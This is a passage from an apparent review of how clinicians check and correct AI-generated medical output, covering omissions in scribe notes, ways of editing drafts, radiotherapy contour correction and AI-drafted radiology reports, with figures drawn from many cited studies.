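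The simplest aid is a checklist of things that every note should contain. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports that omissions from replies to patients are hard to deal with because busy clinicians have to go beyond the patient's question and apply checklists unprompted. Software can supply the checklist as fixed headings, so that a line such as "Allergies: not recorded" shows the doctor the gap in a second or two. But the scribe may fill a heading with invented information, so the software has to be able to leave it blank. In one chest-pain consultation in the Composo study, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold a drug the patient urgently needed.

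Checklists cover only standard items, so they won't include details such as the stairs outside one patient's home. To check for missing details like these, the software can list the facts in the transcript and compare them with the note. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues built such lists for their test consultations, with roughly 25 to 33 core facts in each. If a doctor took three seconds to look for each of 25 facts, she would need 75 seconds, nearly twice as long as reading a 160-word note. The list saves her time only if software does the comparison and shows her the facts it can't find.

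AI models are bad at finding omissions when they are only asked to look for problems. The companion paper tested AI "judges", models that read a transcript and a note and rate the note's quality. The researchers made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower. Random guessing would score 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions or taking votes didn't solve the problem. The researchers think this is because "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to check.

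The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The researchers tried this both as separate steps and as a single long prompt. The last three rows of the table apply their results to 1,000 notes, assuming that 150 omit something important.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
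| Complete notes flagged by mistake | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Names the missing fact | Yes | No |
| Correct flags per 1,000 notes | 37 | 55 |
| False flags per 1,000 notes | 23 | 53 |
| Notes with omissions left unflagged | 113 | 95 |

The single prompt finds more omissions, but about half of its flags are false, and the doctor has to search for the missing fact herself. The separate steps would probably save her more time per flag. Both methods miss most omissions, so a note without a flag is only slightly less likely than average to have one. The flagging thresholds didn't work on notes from the commercial scribes, so each product would need its own thresholds.

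People may not share this weakness. In a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues, cited in the companion paper, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. A doctor who saw the patient can compare the note with her own memory, at least for a few hours.

Bedi and colleagues tested whether software could help people find omissions by flagging source sentences that seemed important and missing from the summary. In the 75 reviews, the share of omissions that clinicians identified themselves was 50% without flags and 60% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The share found by either the clinician or the software rose from 50% to 79%, but this counts every omission the software flagged, even if the clinician did nothing about it. The average review time stayed at about 11 minutes. By an AI model's count, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points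 with or without the flags. Fewer than one flag in five pointed to a true omission, which may be why the clinicians didn't act on more of them.

The problem is worse with longer source documents. To meet its target, the software had to highlight 29% of the source for simulated consultations but more than 60% for long hospital records, so the clinician still has to read most of the record.

Some omissions are also hard to define. Clinical notes repeat information, so an examination finding may be missing from the examination section but mentioned in passing under the diagnosis. Both of Fox and colleagues' methods miss such cases because the finding is still somewhere in the note. Whether the omission matters depends on where the next reader looks. A list drawn from a transcript also cannot include anything that nobody said aloud, such as the label on a pill bottle that the patient held up.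 Fox and colleagues cite a simulated study of medication histories in which adding video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with audio alone.

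## Correcting drafted notes and messages

Once a doctor notices an error in a draft, the time she needs to fix it depends on what the software lets her do. Usually she can edit the text in place. Some software also lets her tell the model what to change and then shows her a revised draft. Other software divides the draft into sections and lets her accept or reject each one. She can also ignore the draft and start from a blank page.

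Editing a draft in place lets the doctor change exactly what she wants, and fixing a single wrong dose takes only a few seconds. But she has to find every place where the error appears and make any new sentence fit the text around it. If she instructs the model instead, it writes the new wording, but she then has to check that it made the change she wanted and no others. Rejecting a section takes one click, but if the section contains one error and six correct statements, she loses the correct ones too. If she starts from a blank page, she has no draft to check but must type everything.

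### Editing compared with instructing

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these methods. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions from patients about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024), and a third typed instructions for the software to revise a draft. After each instruction, the software highlighted what it had added and deleted. Every doctor used all three methods, on different questions. Two other doctors rated all 432 answers without knowing which method had produced each one.

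| | Writing | Editing | Instructing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time, all answers | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 (23.6%) | 51 of 144 (35.4%) |
| Mean time, changed drafts | – | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Mean time, unchanged drafts (calculated from the rows above) | – | 21 s | 25 s |
| Mean length of answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

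Editing was fastest on average mainly because the doctors left three-quarters of the drafts unchanged. When they changed a draft, editing took about as long as writing an answer, and instructing took significantly longer.

As a rough estimate from these figures, changing a draft added about 29 seconds when doctors edited it and 60 seconds when they gave instructions. At those rates, giving instructions is faster than writing without a draft only if fewer than about 45% of drafts need changing. Editing would take about as long as writing without a draft if every draft needed changing.

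These estimates could be well off, because the doctors chose which drafts to change and may have chosen the ones that answered harder questions. Those questions would take more thought with any method, so the 29 and 60 seconds probably include some extra thinking. It also isn't quite fair to compare the 50.2 seconds for changed drafts with the 52.0 seconds for writing, which covers both easy and hard questions. Other doctors answered the same 34 questions from scratch, and their writing times would be a better comparison. Instructing might also get faster with practice, as the doctors had used the software in only one training session.

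Although instructing was slower than editing, the doctors rated it the least mentally and physically demanding of the three methods. They also changed more drafts with it, and raters judged the resulting answers less likely to cause harm than the edited ones. Perhaps people correct more when correcting feels easier, even if it takes longer. But with only nine doctors, a few people's habits could explain why they changed more drafts.

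Doctors liked to add content by instructing the model, because it put the new point in a sensible place and matched the style of the draft. Sharma and colleagues found informal phrasing or mistakes in grammar and punctuation in nine of the answers that doctors had edited by hand, and none in those edited by instruction. Three doctors did one session on their phones, where placing a cursor and deleting long passages were awkward, and all three preferred instructing the model there.

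Giving the model instructions worked less well for shortening a draft. The 51 changed drafts took 134 instructions, and two took seven each. In five cases the model didn't do what the doctor had asked. One doctor asked it to remove the third sentence and it removed the second. Another asked it to remove everything "from eating onwards" and lost two sentences she wanted to keep. The highlighting and the option to go back helped doctors catch such mistakes, so any product that takes instructions probably needs both.

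Neither editing nor instructing suited a draft that was wrong throughout. Doctors who were editing deleted the draft and wrote their own answer, while those who were instructing sometimes had to type the full answer as an instruction, which is more work than writing it from scratch.

### A noticed error that wasn't worth fixing

A doctor reviewed a draft with advice that patients could wash their hair one week after surgery. He would have told them to wait two weeks, but he left the draft unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". He said he had edited only where he strongly disagreed.

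Sharma and colleagues treat the clinician's decision to leave "1 week" in the draft as a sign of automation bias, and he may have given the draft more weight than it deserved. But he had noticed the difference and decided it wasn't worth correcting. Changing "1 week" to "2 weeks" would have taken him about seven seconds on a laptop, so he can't have thought the difference mattered much.

A quicker way to make the change would have helped only if the seconds it took were what put the surgeon off. He may instead have thought that another competent surgeon could reasonably say one week. A colleague in the study pointed out that surgeons differ on such matters and a hospital would want them to give the same advice. In that case, the draft's answer might have been better for the hospital, but it still differs from what the patient's own doctor would have advised, and the patient can't know that.

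### What clinicians change in scribe notes, and why

The ophthalmologists answered general questions with no particular patient in mind, but clinicians who edit an ambient scribe's note have just seen the patient, and the note becomes part of a medical and legal record.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes edited by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They grouped the changes into 713 edits, each covering one or more neighbouring sentences. An edit could fall into several categories, and 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses. Fewer involved terminology (12%) or style (7%).

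Some edits fixed obvious mistakes. For example, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (an epilepsy drug taken twice a day). Others made a statement less certain, such as by changing "due to" to "likely due to". Clinicians also added details that their specialty needs, replaced conversational phrases with medical terms, and turned long paragraphs into lists. The researchers didn't have the recordings and didn't check whether the draft or the clinician was right, so the edits can't all be counted as corrections of errors.

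Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) to find out why they edit notes drafted by an ambient AI scribe. Nearly all had used the scribe in more than 50 visits.

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Professional wording and quicker reading | 26 |
| Precision and completeness for their specialty | 25 |
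| Billing, legal and evidential requirements | 25 |
| Factual accuracy | 17 |

These figures count people, not edits, so they don't show how clinicians divide their editing time. But they suggest that much of the editing goes into drafts that are accurate but don't meet the clinician's needs. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", for legal protection in case the patient did have lupus. A neurosurgeon needed the note to show how many weeks of physical therapy the patient had tried, because an insurer might otherwise refuse to approve an operation.

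The interviews also revealed serious factual errors. One draft assigned a spouse's organ transplant to the patient. Another included a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy because a nurse had come into the room to ask about it. If a doctor has three minutes for a note and spends two restoring her specialty's usual wording, she has only one minute left to notice errors like these.

The scribe at Irvine drafted up to four sections of a note (the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan), and clinicians chose which to insert into the record. The 200 edited notes contained 149 drafted histories and 135 drafted assessments and plans, but only 18 drafted examinations and 12 drafted sets of results. In the interview study, Guo and colleagues conclude that some clinicians use the scribe only for the sections they consider reliable.

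Choosing sections lets a clinician skip the weak parts of a draft without abandoning the tool. But it doesn't help much with the bisoprolol note, because the wrong dose is in a plan that is otherwise useful. Neither study compared this method with the others for speed or safety. The low numbers for examinations and results could also mean those sections needed less editing.

### How much of a note doctors change

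*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 of the notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 of those 960 notes (14.9%) unchanged.

Physicians also rated 356 drafts from their own visits for errors. They found that 18% left out something they would have included, and 11.5% contained something the scribe had made up. They judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One gave the wrong dose in the plan, and another told the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, though the physician hadn't proposed it.

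The pilot can't show how many of the untouched notes contained a serious error, because the researchers didn't match the sample of untouched notes to the sample of rated notes. If serious errors were equally common in both, about eight of the 143 untouched notes would have contained one. The true number would be lower if physicians had read the untouched notes and left them alone because they were correct, and higher if physicians had missed errors when rating their own notes.

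The percentage of words changed is also a poor guide to whether a doctor has checked a note. Correcting the bisoprolol dose changes one word in 160, or 0.6%. Rewriting a paragraph in a preferred style might change 20% of the words and make the patient no safer. In the pilot, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. The physician who changed 1.9% may have been careless, or may have had straightforward patients and not minded the draft's wording.

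Researchers seldom measure how long editing takes. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed 57 studies of AI documentation and found few measures of editing burden. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. By Kieras's figures, they could type about 160 words from scratch in that time. The drafts were probably longer than that, but editing could still use up much of a scribe's benefit.

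### When clinicians set the draft aside

Bypassing is easiest to see in replies to patients, because the software can log whether a clinician started from the draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed such logs for 75 health professionals at NYU Langone Health in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the model's instructions, so better drafts helped, but most still went unused.

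According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the median response time was 331 seconds when healthcare professionals used an AI draft and 355 seconds when they didn't. They chose when to use a draft, and may have done so for easier messages. Even if each used draft does save 24 seconds, a clinician who uses one in five loses time overall if she spends more than six seconds looking at each of the four she rejects.

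The software also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response. Some of those messages may just have said thank you. A clinician gains nothing from glancing at a draft reply to such a message, so the simplest improvement may be to stop generating it. The software would then have to identify which messages need a reply. A mistake could leave a patient's question without a draft, but a clinician would still read the question.

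Earlier pilots found similarly small benefits. At Stanford, clinicians used an average of 20% of drafts and spent no less time on messages, according to HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* (2024). *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians in San Diego, linked drafts to longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. These pilots used older models, but clinicians would still need to read the drafts if the model were better.

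*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always needed to edit the drafts they used. The ophthalmologists in Sharma and colleagues' study left most drafts unchanged, but the study used common questions with fairly standard answers. A real message usually concerns one patient's symptoms, drugs and appointments.

### How different a draft is from what the doctor would write

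In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing an AI draft would need to match the reply a clinician would have written. They collected replies written by clinicians and had a language model match each sentence with the content of AI drafts. Content found only in the draft counted as a deletion, and content found only in the clinician's reply counted as an addition.

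In the best drafts from a commercial model, only 20% of the content matched the clinician's reply, and the drafts covered 43% of what the clinician had written. The researchers combined the two shares into a score of 0.26 (their harmonic mean) and interpreted it as a 26% reduction in editing. When they used one clinician's reply as the "draft" for another clinician, the score was 0.24, so even a competent colleague's draft can score badly. Much of the remaining editing would come from differences between clinicians, which a better general-purpose model can't remove.

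The estimate assumes that a clinician keeps editing until the draft matches what she would have written. The ophthalmologist who let "1 week" stand suggests that people often stop much earlier. Clinicians would therefore probably edit less than the score implies, and patients would receive replies that differ more from their doctors' own advice. No clinician edited a draft in this study, so it can't show where they would stop.

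A draft is hard to fix by editing when it gives an assessment but the clinician wants to ask a question first. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special instructions did so in only 2% of theirs. The models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. A doctor who wants to ask a patient where the pain is before saying anything else will probably discard three paragraphs about possible causes and start again.

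### Heavy editing without clear improvement

Clinicians can also spend a lot of effort editing without improving the text. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a Google system that interviews patients by text, then drafts a note and a message with a diagnosis and plan. A physician must approve the message before the patient receives it. A "clinician cockpit" shows the physician the transcript, note and message side by side, and lets them edit everything except the transcript.

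Patient actors played out 60 scenarios with the AI system, and with junior doctors and other clinicians. All the notes went through the same review, by physicians who didn't know who had interviewed the actor. The physicians thought about 40% of sections across all the groups needed a clinically significant edit. The AI's notes were much longer than the human ones and took slightly more time to review. Many edits only shortened them, for example by removing the reasons for each possible diagnosis. In interviews, the physicians said that reviewing and editing took significant effort.

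Independent physicians then compared the AI's output before and after editing. The edits improved its list of possible diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. They did not clearly improve the accuracy or readability of its notes.

One explanation is that the drafts were already good. They listed the right condition first in 82% of scenarios, so physicians had few diagnoses to improve and more that they could make worse. The researchers also note that physicians may have edited for different readers, such as patients, other doctors or insurers, while the raters applied a single standard. Physicians also corrected statements the system had made up, which could matter a great deal for one patient without noticeably changing an average. Still, the results suggest that the amount of editing is not a reliable sign of good oversight. Much of the effort went into changing the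 length, which the designer could have dealt with in advance.

### Making correction cheaper

These studies suggest several changes to drafts and editing tools. They provide some evidence for shorter drafts and local defaults, but none tested deletion with a single action, correction inside the record, or fixes that carry through to other documents.

Shorter drafts take less time to check and leave less to delete. In NYU's logs, clinicians were more likely to use shorter drafts, but this is a correlation, not an experimental result. Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions, more than any other kind of edit, and suggest two-sentence drafts that the doctor can expand. A short draft may leave out something important, however. In the same study, raters judged the doctors' own short answers less complete and less accurate than the longer AI-assisted ones. A designer should therefore cut repetition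 and stock phrases first. The ophthalmologists almost always deleted closing lines such as "consult your doctor", because the patient was already doing that.

**Local defaults** spare clinicians from making the same correction every day. The drafts in the Indian study gave prices in US dollars and used an unfamiliar abbreviation for a type of surgery. One told patients to fast for six hours, which suits general anaesthesia, but the hospital's patients usually had local anaesthesia and needed to fast for only two. The hospital could put its currency, abbreviations and usual fasting time into the model's instructions once.

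There is encouraging but indirect evidence that such adaptation reduces editing. When Seegmiller and colleagues trained small models on a health system's past replies and on examples of better and worse drafts, the average score on real messages rose from 0.10 to 0.14. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference at the Mayo Clinic. Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. They thought that about 70% of drafts from the clinic's own systems, which could search patients' records, needed no editing, compared with about 28% of drafts from Epic, the company that makes the clinic's record software. The systems also used different models and prompts, so access to records may not explain the whole gap. The clinicians only estimated the editing effort.

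Defaults could also come from the individual doctor's past edits. If a surgeon has changed "1 week" to "2 weeks" five times, the software could offer to save that change as a default. But it should learn only preferences that apply to many patients, never a dose that was right for one. It also shouldn't treat an unedited draft as agreement, because a surgeon who recommends two weeks may not bother to correct "1 week" every time. Several clinicians in Guo and colleagues' interviews wanted more control over what the scribe includes and how long its drafts are, but the study didn't test whether this would save them time.

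**One-action deletion** would put a small delete button beside each sentence or section. Selecting a sentence with a mouse and deleting it takes a little over four seconds by Kieras's figures, while clicking such a button takes 2.5. The gain is small on a laptop but would be larger on a phone, where one ophthalmologist complained of having to hold down the delete key for a long time. Nearly half of the deletions in the study removed two or more sentences, so the button should work on whole paragraphs too. It also needs an undo function, because a doctor could accidentally delete an allergy warning with one tap.

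**Correcting the note inside the record** would remove the need to copy and paste it. In a comparison described by O'Kane and colleagues, most scribes required clinicians to copy the text into the patient's record. With a copy button in the scribe and a keyboard shortcut for pasting, this step takes about six seconds a section, or 24 seconds for a four-section note. Even at Irvine, where the scribe was built into the record system, some clinicians had to copy text to file it under the right diagnosis. Copying also creates a second version of the note. If the doctor corrects a dose after pasting, the scribe's version still contains the error, and any letter the scribe produces from that version may contain it too.

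Software that carried each correction through to linked orders and letters would deal with that problem directly. Correcting the bisoprolol dose in the note, the medication list and the patient's letter would take about seven seconds instead of 20, plus a moment to confirm the other changes. More importantly, the software would correct the letter even if the doctor never thought to open it.

When a doctor corrects a dose from 5 mg to 2.5 mg, the software should list the linked statements it proposes to change and let the doctor approve them together. Replacing every "5 mg" automatically could introduce errors. For example, a correct statement that the doctor reduced the dose from 5 mg to 2.5 mg would become a reduction from 2.5 mg to 2.5 mg. It makes sense to ask for separate confirmation of a prescription, because a mistaken correction there would go straight to the pharmacy.

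## Correcting contours, image findings and report drafts

Correcting a wrong outline on a scan can take minutes, compared with seconds for a wrong dose in a note, because the clinician has to redraw the outline on every slice where it is wrong. Radiotherapy researchers have timed this work, so contouring provides the clearest evidence of how long correcting AI output takes.

### How clinicians correct a contour

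Radiotherapy staff contour the tumour and also nearby organs that the treatment plan should spare. The planning scan is a stack of slices, often 3 mm apart, and a heart appears on 30 or more of them. The AI model labels each pixel of every slice as inside or outside the organ, and the boundary between the two becomes the contour.

The clinician scrolls through the slices and fixes the contour with a brush and an eraser. When she draws an organ from scratch, the software can fill in the slices between the ones she has drawn. *Report on AI-Infused Contouring Workflows for Adaptive Proton Therapy* (2022) describes no such shortcut for local errors in an existing contour, and clinicians had to fix those errors slice by slice.

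### Dice scores and added path length

Developers usually report a contour's accuracy as a Dice score, which measures how much two regions overlap. It is twice the area they share, divided by the sum of their areas:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

Overlap scores range from 0 for regions that don't overlap to 1 for identical regions. They measure how much area is wrong, but a clinician corrects a contour by redrawing its edge. Vaassen, Hazelaar and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of measures for assessing time-saving of automatic organ-at-risk segmentation in radiotherapy*, therefore proposed added path length, the length of line in the corrected contour that wasn't already in the automatic one.

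Suppose an organ fills a 10 cm square on each of 30 slices. One AI contour misses a strip along the right side, and another is slightly too small on every side.

| | Misses a strip | Too small all round |
|---|---|---|
| AI's region | 10 × 9 cm | 9.49 × 9.49 cm |
| Area shared with the organ | 90 cm² | 90 cm² |
| Dice | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Added path length, one slice | 12 cm | 40 cm |
| Added path length, 30 slices | 3.6 m | 12 m |

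The scores are identical, but the contour that is too small needs more than three times as much redrawing. However, its sides are only 2.6 mm out of place, and a clinician might reasonably leave them. If we ignore gaps of up to 3 mm, as some researchers do, its added path length falls to almost zero. Added path length can therefore predict the correction work only if we know which errors clinicians will fix.

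Vaassen and colleagues had one technician correct 235 automatic contours from 20 lung cancer patients. Correction time had a correlation of 0.87 with added path length and −0.32 with Dice. Two heart contours both had a Dice score of 94%, but one needed 678 cm of new line and the other 409 cm. *Novel Autosegmentation Spatial Similarity Metrics Capture the Time Required to Correct Segmentations* (Kiser, Barman and colleagues, 2021) reports correlations of 0.69 and −0.25 for the same two measures when a medical student corrected chest outlines on 329 scans.

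The relationship was weaker in a smaller study by Delopoulos, Marschner and colleagues (2025), *Implementation and clinical evaluation of an in-house thoracic auto-segmentation model*. Across nine chest organs in 11 patients, added path length clearly tracked correction time for only two of the organs. Vaassen and colleagues had pooled organs of different sizes, which probably strengthened their correlation, since a large organ has more edge and takes longer to correct whatever software is used. But Kiser and colleagues studied a single structure and still found a fairly strong link, so the small number of patients may also explain the weaker result. Added path length seems a better guide to correction time than Dice, but a hospital that wants to know how much time it will save should still time its own staff on a few patients.

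### How much time AI contours save

*Evaluating deep learning auto-contouring for lung radiation therapy*, a review of 40 studies, found that 14 reported how fast the software ran but not how long people took to correct its contours. Studies that timed the corrections found large time savings. They include Delopoulos and colleagues' *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* and *BAT-RM* (2026), the developers' own test of a system for cervical cancer.

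| Study | By hand | Checking and correcting AI contours | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delopoulos and colleagues, nine chest organs | 25.2 min | 12.5 min | 50% |
| *AI-Based Dose Compliance*, ten head and neck organs | 21.2 min | 9.3 min | 56% |
| *BAT-RM*, four experts | 49.1 min | 11.9 min | 76% |
| *BAT-RM*, five juniors | 152.3 min | 29.4 min | 81% |

The time saved by correcting an AI contour depends on what the clinician would otherwise have done. Nearly all of the time saved in Delopoulos and colleagues' study came from the lungs, which the clinic's software could not outline automatically. For the oesophagus, the windpipe and the left bronchial tree, correcting the AI's contour took slightly longer than drawing one by hand, though these differences could be due to chance. In the worst case that Vaassen and colleagues recorded, correction took more than four times as long as drawing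 by hand.

### Errors that survive correction

Clinicians also save time by leaving some errors in place. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff adjust the contours to the patient's anatomy at each treatment session. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 physicians do this for bladder cancer. Software carried the target outline over from an earlier scan by one of three methods, two of which used AI-drawn outlines of the bladder and rectum. The physicians then corrected the outline without knowing which method had produced it.

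The researchers looked at 13 places where two of the methods disagreed by more than 5 mm and a nearby landmark, such as a bone, showed the right position. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that started further from the right position also ended further from it. On average, about 70% of the original error remained after correction. The best physician left 43% of the error, and the worst removed essentially none. Physicians with more than two years' contouring experience did somewhat better.

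The physicians had up to 100 minutes for ten cases, which seems generous, and they usually made larger changes to the worse outline. So they often saw that something was wrong but didn't move the line far enough. The target includes tissue where cancer may have spread invisibly, so it has no clear edge to trace, and the physicians may have anchored on the software's line. The researchers chose places with large disagreements, but corrections elsewhere on the outline also removed only about a quarter of the difference between the two methods.

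Radiotherapy plans add a safety margin around the target, which can compensate for some of these errors. With a 3 mm margin, 23% of the test areas would still have received too little radiation after correction, compared with 8% for a 7 mm margin. These areas were small. A wider margin exposes more healthy tissue to radiation.

Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, compared AI contours edited by two oncologists with contours the same oncologists had drawn by hand two months earlier. The AI's prostate contours had an average Dice score of 0.74 against an expert panel's outline. The first oncologist scored 0.85 by hand and 0.81 when editing the AI's contours, and the second scored 0.83 and 0.80. For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, which have clearer edges, the edited contours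 were about as accurate as the manual ones or slightly better.

The oncologists agreed with each other more when they edited the AI contour (0.89, up from 0.78), although both were further from the panel. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when everyone has started from the same AI contour. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest automation bias as one explanation, and as another that the oncologists may have judged the contours good enough. New treatment plans based on the edited contours met the hospital's dose criteria, which is somewhat reassuring. But the researchers seem to have measured the dose to whichever outline they had planned around, so a plan could meet the criteria even if its outline was wrong.

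Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, followed 1,255 patients in routine care at a London hospital trust over 18 months. The share of organ contours that staff used unedited rose from 21.5% to 40%. It rose by about as much when the researchers excluded organs for which the software or local practice had changed. Among the remaining organs, the average similarity between the AI's contours and the final ones stayed about the same, so staff had apparently stopped making small edits. Staff said they no longer corrected parts of an organ where a change wouldn't affect the treatment, such as the spinal canal far from the tumour.

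*ESR Essentials*, a guide from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, treats rising overlap between AI and final contours, together with falling adjustment time, as a possible sign of automation bias. But the same pattern would appear if staff had learned which edits don't matter. Mason and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right and suspect both contribute. A hospital could learn more by checking where the uncorrected errors are, since an error beside the tumour matters far more than one 15 cm away.

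### Finding an error compared with fixing it

A contour is drawn on the scan itself, so a clinician can see at a glance if the line around a tumour cuts into the windpipe. To check a note, she has to read each sentence and compare it with her memory or a transcript. Fixing a contour takes longer than spotting the mistake, because she may have to redraw the line on a dozen slices.

This changes which improvement helps most. The two-stage model's condition for when checking is worthwhile can also be written as L > k + v / (p × d). Suppose an organ's contour takes 10 seconds to check (v) and 120 to fix (k), 30% of contours need fixing (p), and a check finds 90% of those (d). The table compares this case with the drafted note from the earlier example.

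| Checking pays only if an error is worth more than | Drafted note | Contour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,020 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Checking takes half as long | 520 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Correction takes half as long | 1,010 seconds | 97 seconds |

Unlike the note, the contour benefits mostly from quicker correction. The clinician will also leave any error that doesn't seem worth a two-minute repair.

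The contrast is weaker when contours are already good. The experts in *BAT-RM* edited an average of 0.4 slices per case but still took 12 minutes, so they must have spent nearly all of that time checking, unless the count of edits is incomplete. Checking ten organs on 30 slices each takes five minutes even at one second per slice. In the model, if only 2% of contours need fixing, the threshold rises to about 11 minutes, most of it from checking. Checking is also difficult when the target has no visible edge, as physicians found in Guberina and colleagues' study.

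### AI-drafted radiology reports

An AI-drafted radiology report can be wrong about the image, the wording or both. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), the developers of a CT system asked radiologists to estimate how long they took to interpret a scan and write the report. Their estimates averaged 26 minutes without AI and 13 minutes with a draft they could copy and edit. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a neuroradiologist with 25 years' experience reported 30 cases in 28 minutes with AI and 43 without.

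Neither comparison separates time spent writing the report from time spent interpreting the scan. At Kieras's typing speed, a radiologist could type about 470 words in 13 minutes, and dictation is faster. Some of the time saved on CT reports may therefore have come from faster interpretation. That is a benefit if the AI led radiologists to the right places, but a risk if they searched the rest of the scan less carefully.

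AI drafts can be nearly as accurate as radiologists' reports. In a large chest X-ray study described in the systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They judged that 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports had missed a finding.

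These figures describe reports that the AI wrote alone, so they don't show how many errors remain after a radiologist edits and signs a draft. By this measure, patients would be only slightly worse off if radiologists signed every draft unread. If radiologists searched each image as carefully as they did without drafts, the signed reports should contain fewer misses than reports by the AI or a radiologist alone, provided that the two tend to miss different things. But the NHS mammogram readers' results suggest that radiologists may overlook findings that the draft leaves out.

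Expert ratings are also inconclusive. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), a prospective study, junior radiologists either edited AI drafts of chest X-ray reports or wrote their own. At least three of the expert judges preferred the AI-assisted report in 52.7% of comparisons. A senior radiologist revised every report before the hospital issued it.

Correcting a finding on the image doesn't necessarily correct the text. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes how the same product ran on a separate computer in the hospital. The computer received the X-ray and, in about three seconds, sent back a report for the radiologist to paste into the reporting system. The AI didn't receive the radiologist's edits. If she decides that a shadow the AI called pneumonia is a fold of skin, she has to change the finding, the conclusion and any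 advice about antibiotics herself.

Reports would be easier to correct if the software built them from a list of findings. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* mentions a system in which AI findings fill in a chest X-ray template. Reports took about 67 seconds with it, compared with 86 for free text. If the software kept each finding linked to its sentences, a radiologist could delete a false finding once and approve the resulting changes to the text. Likewise, when she trims a blood vessel from the outline of a lung nodule, the nodule's diameter in the report should change, say from 11 mm to 7 mm.

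### Steering the result instead of redrawing it

Another way to make correction easier is to let the clinician show the software what is wrong and have it produce a new result. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example built at Google for pathologists, who often compare a difficult tissue sample with images from past patients. The software searched for similar images, but it might match them by stain colour when the pathologist was looking for glands of a similar shape.

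Pathologists could steer the search by cropping the region that mattered, picking good results as examples, or moving a slider for a concept such as "fused glands". The software represents each image as a list of 128 numbers, and images that look alike have similar lists. The researchers used labelled images to find the direction in which these numbers change as glands become more fused. Moving the slider to +0.5 adds half of that change to the list for the pathologist's image, and the software finds the images whose lists are closest to the new one.

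Twelve pathologists each assessed six prostate images, three with the steering tools and three with a plain list of results. They rated the steered results more useful (4.7 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale) and said the work took less effort (2.8 against 3.3). They also rated the steerable system more capable, but their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate. The study was too small to detect a modest improvement in accuracy, but higher trust without better accuracy could be a problem if it makes people check less.

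Steering still takes time, because the user has to judge each new result. A typical slider adjustment took 15 seconds, and a round of picking examples took 86, partly because pathologists couldn't always tell whether the results were improving. The "fused glands" slider, when set to its maximum, sometimes returned harmless tissue whose small dots looked similar. Some pathologists also changed the search to find out whether a mistake was the software's or their own.

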